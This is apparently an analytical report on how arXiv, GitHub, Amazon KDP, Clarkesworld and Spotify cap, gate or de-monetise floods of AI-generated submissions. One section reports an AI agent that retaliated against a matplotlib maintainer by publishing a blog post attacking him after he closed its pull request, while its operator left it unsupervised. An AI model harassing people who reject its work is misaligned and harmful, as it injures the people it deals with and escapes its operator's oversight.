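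The company said at the time that it had not seen a spike in publishing and expected the change to affect very few publishers, Publishers Weekly reported. According to Holloway (2026), in *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit*, the company has since tightened the limit twice, to ten titles in 2025 and to two new titles per format per week on 21 September 2026. An author can therefore publish two books in the same week, each as an e-book, paperback and hardback. The allowance resets at midnight UTC between Saturday and Sunday, and the limit does not affect books already on sale.

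| In force from | Limit on new titles | Most titles one account could publish in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Before September 2023 | Undisclosed | Unknown |
| September 2023 | Three a day | 1,095 |
| 2025 | Ten a week | 520 |
| 21 September 2026 | Two a week in each format | 104 in each format |

Amazon did not tighten its disclosure rule over the same period. *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026), by Entangled Text, a company that sells AI writing software, compared archived copies of the guidelines and found the wording on AI unchanged. Amazon evidently trusts limits on the number of books more than it trusts disclosure.

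The early limit did not stop the surge in submissions. The Blog Herald's *Self-publishing produced roughly one hundred thousand ebooks a month before ChatGPT* (2026) reports a working paper that counted more than 300,000 new e-books a month on Amazon by late 2025, about triple the number before ChatGPT. A cap was in force for most of that period. Growth might have been faster without it, but a limit of three a day was unlikely to matter much, because about 3,300 accounts could have supplied all 300,000 books at that rate. Under the present limit, supplying that many books would take nearly 35,000 accounts.

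The new cap should therefore limit many more people, though it is too recent for its effect to show. According to The Blog Herald, Amazon also checks publishers' identities, which makes it harder to get round the cap with extra accounts. In *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’*, Rogelberg (2026) described a study that found thousands of self-published books on Amazon that were at least half AI-generated. Counting such books again in 2027, along with the accounts that published them, would test the cap better than counting all new titles.

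Two books a week is generous for anyone writing one book at a time, but the limit hurts authors with a backlist. An author who has just recovered the rights to 30 old novels could have republished them in ten days under the 2023 limit and now needs 15 weeks. In a note in *What file formats are supported for eBook manuscripts?*, Amazon invites people who regularly create many titles to ask for an exception, which helps publishing companies more than it helps such an author.

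The rival store Kobo has gone further by rejecting books. Holloway reports that it turned down 45 percent of the titles people tried to upload, partly so that its staff had more time for human authors. Kobo has to judge each book and risks making wrong accusations, whereas Amazon's cap treats a careful novelist and a content farm alike.

### GitHub: limits on open pull requests

In June 2026, GitHub began letting a project's maintainers limit how many pull requests each contributor can have open at once. Maintainers choose the number; curl's, for example, allow two. The limit applies to everyone without write access, meaning permission to change the project's code directly. A contributor who reaches it must close a pull request, or wait for a maintainer to merge or close one, before opening another.

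Pull requests that an AI agent opens for someone count towards that person's limit, so contributors can't use an agent to exceed it. Drafts, which mark work as not ready for review, do not count. That is reasonable if maintainers ignore drafts, though an agent could still fill a project's list of pull requests with them. Maintainers can put trusted contributors on a bypass list, which exempts them from the limit without giving them other rights over the project.

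GitHub already had interaction limits, which restrict who can comment or contribute, but these were temporary measures for calming things down. The new per-person limit stays until maintainers change it and, unlike GitHub's option to turn off pull requests, still lets strangers contribute.

GitHub justified the feature by citing growth in merged pull requests, from about 25 million a month in January 2023 to more than 90 million now. The increase shows how much more code people are producing, but it does not measure the size of the flood of submissions. It excludes pull requests that maintainers rejected or never looked at, and it probably consists largely of work by project members, who are exempt from the limit.

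The evidence that the limits help comes from maintainers whom GitHub quoted in its own announcement. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, a popular tool for installing software, said enthusiastic users had long sent many pull requests needing "near identical review", and that AI had made this worse. The OpenClaw project, whose software ran the agent in the matplotlib episode, had built its own bots to fight spam. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, another agent project, said the limit had "helped us want to review pull requests again", because nobody could open five or ten bad ones at once.

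GitHub chose these maintainers, and Tindle said only that he expected the backlog to improve. His remark about wanting to review still deserves attention, because reviewers often become discouraged before they leave. A cap might keep volunteers working even if it removed few submissions.

How much a cap can remove depends on who is submitting. A limit of two would have held the account that Lamb saw open 12 pull requests in under three hours to two. But nearly all of the growth that Lamb found in first-time senders could pass under a per-person limit, as could the 2,000 accounts that send one submission each. A cap looks more promising in the 2025 data from Afroz and colleagues, where people who sent a project at least two pull requests accounted for most of the increase. But even someone who sent 20 over a year may never have had more than one open at once.

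The limit also applies to each project separately. Lamb saw some accounts send work to 20 projects. With a limit of two at each, such an account could still have 40 pull requests open. GitHub acknowledges this gap and is exploring controls that work across projects. It is also developing limits on issues, the bug reports and requests that users file, and a way for contributors to bypass the limit automatically through account age, membership of the organisation that owns the project or an earlier merged change. An earlier merged change is the best of these signals because a maintainer has already found the person's work useful. Account age is easier to fake, since anyone can register accounts now and use them next year.

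### arXiv: two a month

On 1 October 2026, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two new papers per calendar month, whatever the field. It kept its 2024 limit of three active submissions at a time. Gault (2026) reported that before October, moderators decided for themselves whether to limit a particular person.

Writing time no longer limits how many papers a person can submit. 闻乐 (2026) recalls that the researcher Raphael Wimmer used an AI tool to write up, in 54 seconds, an experiment he had never done. In September 2026 arXiv received 40,363 submissions, twice as many as two years before, and almost 9,000 support tickets, about one for every four or five papers. Its artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in the same two years. Moderators complained of thin papers, dense AI-written papers and "salami papers", which spread one study over several articles.

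The detailed rules, which 闻乐 set out, follow from what arXiv is trying to ration:

- Rejected papers count, because they take up moderators' time too.
- A paper that the submitter withdraws before arXiv announces it does not count.
- The two places cover all categories together, so nobody can send two papers to each.
- Only the person who submits a paper uses up a place, and the co-authors keep theirs.
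- Conference deadlines bring no exception, and arXiv advises people to plan ahead.

Revised versions of a paper fall under a separate limit, one a week after the fifth version.

With the monthly limit alone, someone could submit two papers on 31 October and two more on 1 November. The limit of three active papers blocks the fourth if the first two are still with the moderators.

### October's record

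Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported that arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October. That is about 4 percent more than in September, but about 1 percent more per day, because October is a day longer.

| Month | Submissions | Per day | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | 329 | Boboris |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | 686 | Boboris |
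| September 2025 | about 26,000 | about 870 | Singh |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | 1,345 | Boboris |
| October 2026, the first month of the cap | 42,152 | 1,360 | Times Higher Education |

The daily rate rose only slightly in October, but this doesn't show whether the cap slowed submissions, because the answer depends on how days are counted. Between September 2025 and September 2026 the daily rate grew by an average of 3.7 percent a month. Another month of such growth would have brought about 43,250 papers in October, 1,100 more than the actual number. But September and October 2026 each had 22 weekdays, and October's extra day was a Saturday. If researchers submit mainly on weekdays, the expected figure is only about 41,850, and the actual number was slightly above the trend.

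The trend is also uncertain. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reported that arXiv first passed 30,000 monthly submissions in March 2026, which implies growth of about 5 percent a month from then to September. arXiv has also set records in October in earlier years, so some of the rise may be seasonal.

October's submission count makes a large immediate effect less likely. If the cap had removed a tenth of all submissions, there would have been about 46,800 without it, a 16 percent rise in a single month. Such a rise is possible but would be unusually steep.

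The cap's effect is also hard to measure because everyone is capped, which leaves no uncapped authors for comparison. Researchers could compare fields instead. If few people in a branch of mathematics ever sent more than two papers a month, the cap can hardly have affected that branch. Researchers could compare the change there with the change in artificial intelligence, where presumably many more people exceeded two a month. They would need data from several months before and after October, and from the same months in earlier years to account for seasonal variation.

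arXiv's *Monthly Submissions* page offers the totals since 1991 as a file to download, which is enough for the seasonal comparison. Totals cannot show who hit the cap. arXiv's page for each paper names its submitter, so outsiders could count announced papers per person, but only arXiv knows about the rejected ones. The most useful figures would be:

- the share of September's papers that came from people sending more than two, which is the most the cap could have removed
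- the number of different submitters in each month, because a sudden rise would suggest that co-authors had begun to take turns
- the time papers wait for a moderator, and the number of support tickets

arXiv adopted the cap to relieve its moderators, so waiting time is the most important measure of whether it works. The cap could reduce their workload even as total submissions keep rising, if the papers it kept out were the ones that took longest to handle.

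### The dispute over arXiv's cap

arXiv argues mainly from fairness. In a statement that Gault quoted, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a relatively small proportion of authors were sending many low-quality papers and using up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, so that other people's papers could wait for days or weeks. An equal ration shares out the volunteers' attention. arXiv also presents the cap as a stopgap, to last while it improves its moderation tools and works out how many papers a researcher with AI tools can reasonably produce.

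Avasthi (2026), a biologist and preprint advocate, objects that if a small group causes the trouble, arXiv should act against that group rather than limit every field, including those where submissions had only doubled. But arXiv's moderators could already limit individuals, and submissions doubled anyway. Identifying the offenders requires reading their papers, which moderators don't have time to do. A limit on artificial intelligence papers alone would also have encouraged people to file the same papers under a neighbouring subject.

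The honest authors Avasthi has in mind are a laboratory with three papers to show for two years' work, a student posting thesis chapters and anyone with a conference deadline. The cap barely affects the laboratory, since a co-author can submit the third paper the same day. The student has no co-author to submit for her, so posting six chapters would take three months. The cap most restricts people who work alone and regularly write more than 24 papers a year. Few people did so before AI. Some of them are surely flooding the server, but prolific authors who spoke to Times Higher Education defended their output.

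The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around arXiv's limit by having different co-authors submit, and Avasthi points out that a paper mill, a business that produces fake papers for sale, can do the same. With ten submitters, it could submit 20 papers a month. Since January, new authors have needed an endorsement from an established one, which makes new submitters harder to find. Counting a paper against every author's limit, instead of only the submitter's, would close the loophole, but the head of a large laboratory, whose name goes on dozens of papers a year, would then use up the allowance of everyone who works there.

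Avasthi's broadest complaint is that the cap ties the pace of science to moderators' time. Researchers who use AI and automated laboratories can now get from a question to a result in days, so they reach the limit first, although theirs may be the work others most want to see early. She is right about this effect, but moderators' time also limits the pace without a cap, because papers then wait in a queue. The cap makes prolific submitters wait instead of everyone. That seems the better choice as long as human moderators check each paper, but it gets harder to defend if software can take over much of the checking.

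A cap also affects what people write. Rejected papers count toward it, so authors have a reason to hold back unusual work that a moderator might not like. Avasthi wants preprint servers to carry small things too, such as a single figure with its data or a failed experiment, but few authors will use one of their two places on those. arXiv would probably welcome fewer small papers, but authors may merge several thin results into one longer submission, which will take moderators longer to check.

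arXiv has promised to monitor the cap and adjust it but, as Avasthi notes, has not said what would lead it to lift the limit. Amazon also said in 2023 that it might adjust its number, and every adjustment since has been downwards. arXiv could tie the limit to waiting time, for example by allowing a third paper once most submissions clear moderation within a few days.

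## Closing the door or restricting who may submit

Some platforms go beyond capping each stranger's submissions and restrict who may submit at all. They close submissions to everyone for a while, or they admit only people with some sign of trust, such as a colleague's endorsement or an accepted paper. Closing submissions stops a flood the same day but also shuts out good work. Admitting people with a sign of trust lets some of that work through. How well that restriction works depends on how hard the sign is to fake and how many honest people lack it.

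### Clarkesworld closes and reopens

Clarkesworld pays 12 cents a word for science fiction and fantasy, so a 5,000-word story earns $600, and anyone can submit all year round. Before ChatGPT it received about 1,100 stories a month, and its editor, Neil Clarke, rejected about ten of them as plagiarised. Black Gate's *Flood of AI-Written Fiction Shuts Down Clarkesworld Submissions* quotes his figures of 100 bans in January 2023 and more than 500 in the first three weeks of February. Clarke told NPR, in WDIY's *Sci-Fi magazine stops submissions after flood of AI generated stories*, that by noon on 20 February the magazine had received 700 genuine stories and 500 machine-written ones that month. More than 50 submissions had come in that morning, and he closed submissions.

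The number of bans roughly matches the number of generated stories, so most of the banned submitters had probably sent only one, and a limit on submissions per person would have stopped almost none of them.

Clarke had already considered the other remedies. In *A Concerning Trend* (Clarke, 2023), written five days before the closure, he objected that detectors miss generated text and flag human text, and that no short-fiction magazine could afford to build a commercial one into its submission process. One company sold detection while offering writers a tool to evade it. He told Quartz that his team had tried every detector they knew of and found them all easy to evade. He thought reading fees would drive away too many genuine authors, and he ruled out paper manuscripts as unworkable.

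He also refused to restrict submissions to writers he knew, because new ideas in the genre tend to come from new writers and the field would stagnate without them. He did not block the three countries that produced most of the fakes, because genuine authors lived there too. He would not even name the countries, in case readers began to distrust everyone from them.

Clarkesworld reopened in March 2023 and has taken submissions since. It received 14,805 stories in 2025, or about 1,233 a month, according to *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats* (Clarke, 2026). That count excludes stories so plainly generated that Clarke banned the sender, but it includes "suspicious" ones, which he thinks AI may have helped to write or translate. The monthly average was about 130 higher than in 2024, and suspicious stories rose by about the same number, so ordinary submissions held steady and the new process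 evidently hasn't driven writers away.

### Two queues

Every story now goes through an automated check that Clarke wrote himself and keeps adjusting. He doesn't say what it looks for, apart from whether he has flagged the author before. Stories that pass go to the magazine's volunteer and staff readers, and the rest go into a separate queue that only Clarke reads. He bans people only when he is certain. If he is 99 percent sure, he rejects the story and flags the author. He moves stories that the check wrongly caught back to the main queue, and the magazine has published some of them.

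A wrongly sorted story waits a few hours longer, or up to a couple of weeks during a surge. The magazine has no monthly limit on acceptances, so the delay doesn't cause the author to lose a place. Stack Overflow's moderators, by comparison, could suspend people for 30 days for a first offence.

Clarke describes the check as a pressure valve and says its purpose was never to save time. In the running example of 500 submissions a week, it can still be worth doing. Suppose the check sends 400 of the 475 bad submissions and one of the 25 good ones to the second queue. The main queue then holds 24 good and 75 bad submissions. At an hour for each good one and 20 minutes for each bad one, these take 49 hours to review, and the reviewers have 50. The editor is left with the other 401. If he can dismiss each bad one in two minutes, he needs about 14 extra hours a week, but at 20 minutes each he would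 need 134.

Clarke reports that this second queue has added substantially to his workload and that the stories in it are getting harder to dismiss. The early waves were wholly generated and came from outside the United States. Now the submissions are more often partly generated, and more of them come from the United States than from any other country. A ban on the three countries of 2023 would have shut out genuine writers and missed most of today's slop.

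The quality of the magazine's submissions seems to have held up. In 2025, 179 stories reached the second round of reading, 20 fewer than the year before. Clarke thinks the number fell because editors, who are pickier than volunteers, read a larger share of the first round. Acceptances rose slightly. No suspicious story got past the first round, but Clarke's rule was to stop them there, so this is little evidence of how good they were.

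Other magazines limited when they took submissions or whom they took them from. Wildhouse Publishing's *AI and Book Publishing* (2026) reports that *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction* closed its form a few months after Clarkesworld did, that a run of "indefinitely closed" notices followed, and that some editors moved towards trusted contributors. Clarke had predicted in 2023 that limited submission windows would bring only a short reprieve. They do give editors time to work through a known number of stories, but that number can be large. Uncanny Magazine's *The Uncanny Valley* mentions 2,800 stories from a single window of 25 August to 8 September, or about 190 a day, compared with about 40 at Clarkesworld.

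An editor at Strange Horizons chose to do less. She does not want to read submissions with suspicion or research authors' pasts, and she would let some cheaters through to avoid blocking "people who should have been let in". This does a magazine less harm than it sounds, because an editor can reject a dull story without deciding who wrote it.

### Closing pull requests

Code projects could not easily block or restrict pull requests until February 2026, when GitHub added two settings. One turns pull requests off and hides existing ones, which suits a project that only publishes a copy of its code. The other keeps pull requests visible but lets only collaborators, the people with write access, open new ones.

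Steve Ruiz, who created the drawing tool tldraw, had already closed his project to outside pull requests. In *GitHub Is Thinking About Killing Pull Requests*, Danjou reports Ruiz's reasoning that once writing code is the easy part, a project gains little from having outsiders do it. Danjou also cites an estimate by Xavier Portilla Edo, an infrastructure lead at the company Voiceflow, that one in ten AI-generated pull requests is legitimate. If each check takes 30 minutes, a maintainer would spend five hours to find one legitimate pull request. A maintainer whose own coding agent can write the same change in one hour loses no time by refusing outside code.

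Danjou objects that the setting also keeps out everyone else, and he compares it to bolting the front door "because you can't build a better lock". He would rather pull requests include evidence that the sender understands the project and will stay to maintain the change. He doesn't say how to produce evidence that an agent could not also write.

Write access is the hardest sign of trust to fake, because a maintainer grants it by hand to somebody he knows. But it is far more access than a person needs to propose a change. Under this setting, a project that wants proposals from a promising stranger has to let him alter its code directly, which is dangerous. In 2024, a contributor to the compression tool XZ Utils, who had spent more than two years earning its maintainer's trust, turned out to have planted a backdoor.

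### Vouching

Mitchell Hashimoto, who develops the terminal program Ghostty, built Vouch, a system that gives approved users only the right to submit. Each project using it keeps a plain text file of usernames. A collaborator adds someone by writing "vouch" in a comment, and software can close pull requests from anyone not on the list. A collaborator can also "denounce" a sender, which blocks that account. Writing as mitchellh in *Vouch*, Hashimoto argues that projects have to make their trust explicit now that effort no longer filters out unqualified people. He leaves the criteria to each project, saying in a summary quoted by Willison (2026) in *Vouch* that he is "not the value police for the world".

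A vouch list can save reviewers a great deal of time. Suppose that in the running example 15 of the 25 good submissions, and only 25 of the 475 bad ones, come from people the maintainers already know. With a vouch list, review time falls from 11,000 minutes a week to 1,400, or from 440 minutes per good submission to 93. The reviewers miss ten good submissions from strangers, but finding those would have taken another 9,600 minutes, or 16 hours each.

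A vouch rests on one maintainer's judgment, so it is only as reliable as the checks that maintainer made before giving it. Ghostty asks people to discuss a change before sending code, but an agent can hold that discussion too, as Lamb's experience with unedited agent replies suggests. Once vouched for, the agent can send code without limit until someone notices. A project can instead use Vouch to admit everyone except people it has denounced, but a denounced sender can register a new account.

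Vouch lets projects import each other's lists, so a good contributor trusted by one project doesn't have to introduce herself again to the others. A careless project can also let untrustworthy people into every project that imports its list. rosslazer, in *Show HN*, describes a website that collects all the public lists and computes a score for each user, giving more weight to vouches from projects with many stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. He planned to let projects approve contributors automatically based on the score. But anyone can start a project and vouch for himself, and some people sell GitHub stars, so the score would be easy to inflate.

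Denouncements spread between projects through the same links. Danjou notes that Ghostty permanently bans people who submit bad AI-generated code and puts their names on its public list. If other projects import that list, one wrong decision shuts a person out of all of them, and Vouch has no central appeals process.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

An AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a pull request to matplotlib that broke the project's rule that a human must be able to explain any new code. The agent had picked a task labelled "Good first issue", which matplotlib keeps for beginners. After Scott Shambaugh closed the pull request, the agent attacked him in a blog post in February 2026. Its operator later came forward anonymously. Shambaugh gives his account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog.

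The operator called the project a social experiment. He had told the agent to find bugs in scientific software, fix them, open pull requests and blog about it. When it reported comments from maintainers, he usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The file defining its personality described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down when it was right. He said he neither ordered the attack nor read it beforehand. He left the agent running for six days after the attack.

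Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the roughly 1,100-word post without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human posed as an agent. As evidence that the agent acted alone, he cites 59 hours of continuous activity, with research and long posts following one another too fast for a person. But nobody can verify the operator's story, and only the actions on GitHub left a public log. One reader doubted that the agent had acted alone because the post's tone was so unlike the rest of the agent's blog. Shambaugh thinks who was responsible matters less than the fact that personal harassment has become easy to produce and hard to trace.

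Anyone who enforces a restriction by hand is exposed to this. Software that closes a pull request under a published rule might attract less of it, since no one person has refused the work. The episode also shows that an agent can produce the signs a maintainer might check to see whether a stranger is serious. MJ Rathbun had a GitHub profile, a website, a blog and a record of activity, and the agent had produced most of them with very little help. According to Mossdorf, in *WTF*, Shambaugh's explanation for closing the request referred to the account's own website. Matplotlib could apply its rule easily because this agent did not pretend to be a person.

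### Endorsements, prior review and identity numbers

Until January 2026, a newcomer to arXiv usually needed only an email address from a university or research institute, which millions of people have whether or not they can write a physics paper. To reduce fraudulent submissions, arXiv has since 21 January required first-time submitters to get an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field (Library Learning Space, 2026). People who have already posted in the same section are exempt.

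An endorsement is harder to get than an address because a particular person has to agree to it. But if endorsers have nothing to lose, some will do it for a friend or for money. arXiv's mathematics section also endorses some people automatically. *Math Endorsement* explains that someone with an institutional address may qualify by claiming ownership of a paper that a co-author submitted. A paper mill that sells places on its author lists could in principle exploit this. One paper with ten paying co-authors would give all ten a paper to claim, though each would still need an institutional address.

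arXiv's computer science section applies a stricter test to review articles, which survey existing research, and to position papers, which argue a point of view. Under *Attention Authors* (2025), a journal or conference must already have accepted such a paper after peer review. arXiv told 404 Media that it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them, according to The Decoder, little more than annotated bibliographies. Officially arXiv had never accepted these types of paper at all. Moderators had let them in at their discretion while they were rare and mostly good.

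Proof of acceptance is hard to earn honestly, but a dishonest author can pay a journal that accepts anything. Moderators must therefore still judge whether the venue is legitimate, though that takes less time than judging the paper. The rule shifts some of the work to journals and conferences, which are also flooded with submissions. Submissions to AAAI, a leading AI conference, rose from roughly 13,000 for 2025 to nearly 29,000 for 2026. The rule also removes the main benefit of a preprint, that people can read it before peer review is finished.

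arXiv uses the same test as a punishment. Authors who leave obvious traces of unchecked AI output in a paper, such as a chatbot's offer to make changes, can receive a one-year ban. After that they may submit only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted, Times Higher Education reported. Used this way, the gate falls on people who have already wasted a moderator's time, and newcomers keep the ordinary route.

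SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, asks for much less. Submitters must have a public ORCID, a free identification number for researchers, under the same name as on the paper and the account. SocArXiv doesn't check the number any further and admits that this is not foolproof. A person can register an ORCID in minutes, and so can an AI agent with an email account. The requirement may still deter people who send junk carelessly. Clarke had hoped for a similar effect from requiring browser cookies, which many of his spammers had blocked. SocArXiv could later require details confirmed by an employer, which are harder to invent.

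SocArXiv also stopped accepting new papers in the arts and humanities. Much of the junk it received was in religion, philosophy and language studies, where it had no expert moderators. Excluding whole subjects is crude, but it doesn't require authors to prove who they are, and honest authors in those fields can submit to another free archive that SocArXiv recommends.

### Fees and deposits

Platforms can charge a fee without judging who wrote a submission, and the fee directly counters what changed in 2022, when submitting began to take less effort. It could also pay for reviewing. At $3 a story, Clarkesworld's 14,805 submissions in 2025 would have brought in about $44,000.

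However, a $3 submission fee would be high compared with what a writer can expect to earn. Only 1.2 percent of Clarkesworld's stories reached the second round, so the average story had at most a 1.2 percent chance of earning, say, $600, or an expected payment of no more than about $7. The fee would take nearly half of that, and most stories go to several magazines before one buys them. Junk submissions have an even lower expected payment, but the people who sent them in February 2023 came because promoters told them the money was easy, so they might have paid $3 once. A fee would also earn the magazine money from stories it rejects, giving it a reason to attract more of them.

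A refundable deposit looks fairer because it would cost careless senders much more than honest ones, but honest senders would still need the money up front and a way to pay it. Suppose each sender deposits $20 and gets it back unless a reviewer judges the work to be junk. If reviewers wrongly keep 1 percent of honest senders' deposits and rightly keep 90 percent of careless senders' deposits, a submission costs an honest sender 20 cents on average and a careless one $18. But $20 can be several days' pay in India and Nigeria, which are both among Clarkesworld's ten largest sources of stories. Keeping a deposit would also require at least as much certainty as Clarke requires for a ban. He is not certain about partly generated stories, the category that is growing, so he would have to return those deposits.

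Since 2017, Valve has charged developers $100 for each game on Steam and credited it back once the game has earned $1,000, much like a deposit. If Haro's estimate is right that the median game with any reviews earns about $300, most developers never get the money back. Steam nevertheless had a record month for new games in November 2026. There would probably be more games without the fee, but a charge of this size has not prevented a flood, because $100 will not deter a developer who has spent weeks on a game or hopes for a hit.

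IJCAI-ECAI, another large AI conference, charged $100 a paper in 2026 but waived the fee for papers whose authors had no other submission there. This spares newcomers with one paper and charges those who submit many, though a rich laboratory will hardly notice the expense. Total submissions would be a poor guide to the fee's effect, since AAAI's total changed sharply without one.

Fees are least effective at deterring people who think their submissions are good. Most people who send AI-generated code seem to mean well, and those who are sure their agent's patch is good expect to get their deposit back. The curl project decided against charging people who report security flaws. A reader commenting on Shambaugh's post proposed that projects accept pull requests from AI agents for about $100 in Bitcoin, but agents that didn't identify themselves would avoid the payment.

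### What gates cost newcomers

The clearest complaint about arXiv's endorsement rule comes from an independent researcher who wrote to arXiv in January 2026. *Open Letter* (2026) argues that the rule systematically disadvantages people without an institutional affiliation. The researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, and arXiv replied that it could not make exceptions. This is one side's account of a single case, but the argument applies to anyone who does not already know a published author in the field, since such a person cannot earn an endorsement by doing better work.

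People affiliated with an institution can often avoid such restrictions. When arXiv tightened its rule on review articles, the Stanford Digital Repository told Stanford authors they could post theirs there and get a permanent identifier immediately. An unaffiliated author with the same paper must first get it accepted by a journal.

SocArXiv's moderators would answer that a disproportionate share of their spam comes from independent scholars. That may well be true, and it makes affiliation a useful predictor of spam. Screening by affiliation is still unfair to individuals, as the country ban that Clarke refused to impose would have been. His approach avoids that problem, but it has also made it harder for some outsiders to submit. Clarkesworld used to open short submission windows for stories in other languages, with what he calls very positive results, but they are on hold because of the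 hours he spends dealing with AI. Since the magazine also refuses machine translation, writers who don't know English currently have no way to submit.

Pinto and colleagues found that casual contributors make up about half of the contributors to popular open-source projects but make few of the changes. A project that admits only collaborators therefore loses very little code in the short term, but it also loses a large part of the group from which it might recruit its next maintainers. GitHub leaves its restrictions optional because it acknowledges that they can fall disproportionately on first-time contributors acting in good faith. Stack Overflow may have lost first-time contributors after it banned generated answers, even though it never restricted who could post.

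Nobody has counted the newcomers these restrictions turned away, because people who cannot submit leave no record. arXiv could publish how many people ask for an endorsement and never get one. A code project could read a random sample of the pull requests its vouch list has closed. In the example above, a sample of 23 of the 460 pull requests from strangers would take about eight hours to read and contain, on average, half a good submission. That is far too much reading to be a good way of finding code, but the maintainers would learn whom they are refusing if they did it once or twice a year.

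The researcher who wrote to arXiv proposed a provisional route in which staff would hold an unendorsed paper and decide on it themselves. With everyone limited to two new papers a month, a few prolific submitters could not fill the queue. But moderators would have to read the papers, and arXiv introduced the endorsement rule because its moderators were already overstretched.

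## Cutting the reward for mass submission

A platform that pays for work can also make mass submission less profitable. It does not need to determine whether a person or a machine wrote each item, as long as submitters lose money on junk but not on good work.

### The sender's sum

Someone who submits purely for money can work out whether it is worthwhile from one line:

expected gain = chance of payment × payment − cost of making and sending the item

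Before 2022, the work of writing a story usually deterred mass submission. A one in 10,000 chance of earning $600 is worth six cents, too little to justify 20 hours of writing. If generating and sending the story costs one cent, the same chance yields an expected profit of five cents, and the sender can repeat it a thousand times.

Lowering the reward for submissions tends to drive away careful contributors before careless ones. Suppose a software project pays $500 for each confirmed security flaw. A careful researcher spends 20 hours on a report with an even chance of success, and so earns an average of $12.50 an hour. A careless sender spends ten cents on a generated report with a one in 500 chance, and gains an average of 90 cents. If the project halves the bounty, the researcher's average pay falls to $6.25 an hour, while the careless sender still gains an average of 40 cents a report.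 The careless sender loses money only once the bounty drops below $50, when the researcher would be earning less than $1.25 an hour.

Banning accounts works better in this example. If the project bans an account after three junk reports, and setting up a new one takes $5 worth of effort, each junk report costs the sender about $1.77 and brings in $1. The researcher loses nothing, as long as reviewers can tell an honest mistake from junk.

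Royalties add up over many tracks. Spotify, the largest music streaming service, gives each track a share of a monthly pool in proportion to its plays, according to Label Worx's *How Spotify Royalty Calculations Work Regarding Minimum Stream Eligibility*. iMusician, which delivers artists' music to streaming services, puts the result at about €0.004 a play. Suppose somebody generates 10,000 tracks at two cents each, and in a year 9,000 of them get five plays each, 990 get 300 each and ten get 10,000 each.

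| What the service does | Plays that earn money | Income | Gain after €200 in costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for every play | 442,000 | €1,768 | €1,568 |
| Halves the royalty | 442,000 | €884 | €684 |
| Pays nothing for tracks under 1,000 plays a year | 100,000 | €400 | €200 |
| Applies that threshold and stops recommending the tracks, which cuts their plays by 80 percent | 20,000 | €80 | −€120 |

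The threshold removes more than three quarters of the income but still pays for the ten tracks that found an audience. It also makes confiscation more effective. Without a threshold, if the service withholds all the money from accounts it catches, the uploader still profits unless the chance of being caught exceeds 89 percent. With the threshold, a 50 percent chance is enough to remove the profit.

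### Spotify's threshold

Since April 2024, a track on Spotify has needed at least 1,000 plays in the previous 12 months to earn recording royalties. According to Spotify's *Track monetization eligibility*, a track also needs a minimum number of different listeners, which the company keeps secret so that nobody can qualify by playing one song hundreds of times.

Spotify's *Why don’t songs with fewer than 1,000 annual streams earn recording royalties* (2024) reports that tens of millions of tracks below this threshold had been earning about two cents a month each, or about 0.5 percent of the royalty pool in total. With a pool of more than $10 billion, that comes to roughly $50 million a year. Spotify now distributes all of that money to tracks above the threshold.

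Spotify also argues that much of this money never reached musicians, because distributors, the companies that deliver music to streaming services, usually require a balance of $2 to $50 before they pay out. But an artist's balance combines earnings from all her songs on all services. Someone with 12 songs at 900 plays each gives up about €43 a year from Spotify, which might well have been enough to withdraw. Music Business Worldwide's *Music streaming platforms now host quarter of a BILLION tracks* (2026) reports that Believe, which owns the distributor TuneCore, calls such models unfair because they take money from rising artists and give it to established ones. Others want Spotify to raise the threshold.

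### Tracks that bots play

A threshold on plays does little to stop someone who can fake them. In 2026 a North Carolina musician pleaded guilty to a scheme in which bot accounts streamed hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs billions of times. The scheme earned more than $8 million in royalties, according to Venable (2026), a law firm. Generated music helps this kind of fraud because the fraudster can spread the fake plays over so many songs that none stands out. A threshold still makes that harder, since each song must now get at least 1,000 plays a year before it earns anything.

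Services therefore refuse to pay for plays they identify as fake. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that up to 85 percent of plays of fully generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8 percent for the whole catalogue. But generated tracks get only 1 to 3 percent of all plays on Deezer, so they would account for at most about a third of the fake plays, and deleting them all would leave most of the fraud in place.

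Spotify also fines the music's supplier when it finds flagrant fraud. The fine is €10 per track for each month in which Spotify detects it, according to EmuBands' *How to Avoid Spotify Penalty Fines*. EmuBands, a distributor, passes the fine on to the artist. At €0.004 a play, €10 equals the income from 2,500 plays, so anyone spreading bots thinly over many tracks can lose more on a fined track than it earns.

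The fine for fake plays also falls on artists who did nothing wrong. EmuBands has found genuine artists who owed it because their songs were put on bot-driven playlists without their knowledge. When artists tell TuneCore they never bought plays, it points to Spotify's detection methods, which Spotify does not publish. Artists have no obvious way to prove they didn't pay for the bots, and a malicious rival could presumably buy fake plays of their songs to get them fined.

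### Tracks that people play

Some people do listen to generated music. Tubefilter (2026) reported that SlopTracker, a group that monitors such music, claims 49 uploaders have earned about $2.5 million from these listeners at the expense of human musicians. That is about $51,000 each, which a threshold of 1,000 plays would not have prevented.

On Deezer, non-fraudulent plays of generated tracks would make up roughly 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all listening, although these tracks account for about half of new uploads on the busiest days. This share is a poor measure of demand because Deezer keeps the tracks out of its recommendations, which the company says is why the share is low. In a 2026 Ipsos survey for Deezer, 61 percent of streaming users said they would listen to fully generated music at least once out of curiosity, down five points in a year, and 41 percent wanted to filter it out, Wendel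 reported.

The services disagree about whether to pay for this listening:

| Service | Recommendations | Plays by real people | Plays by bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify | Leaves out "AI Persona" profiles and tracks it judges to be slop or spam | Pays, above the threshold | Pays nothing and may fine the supplier |
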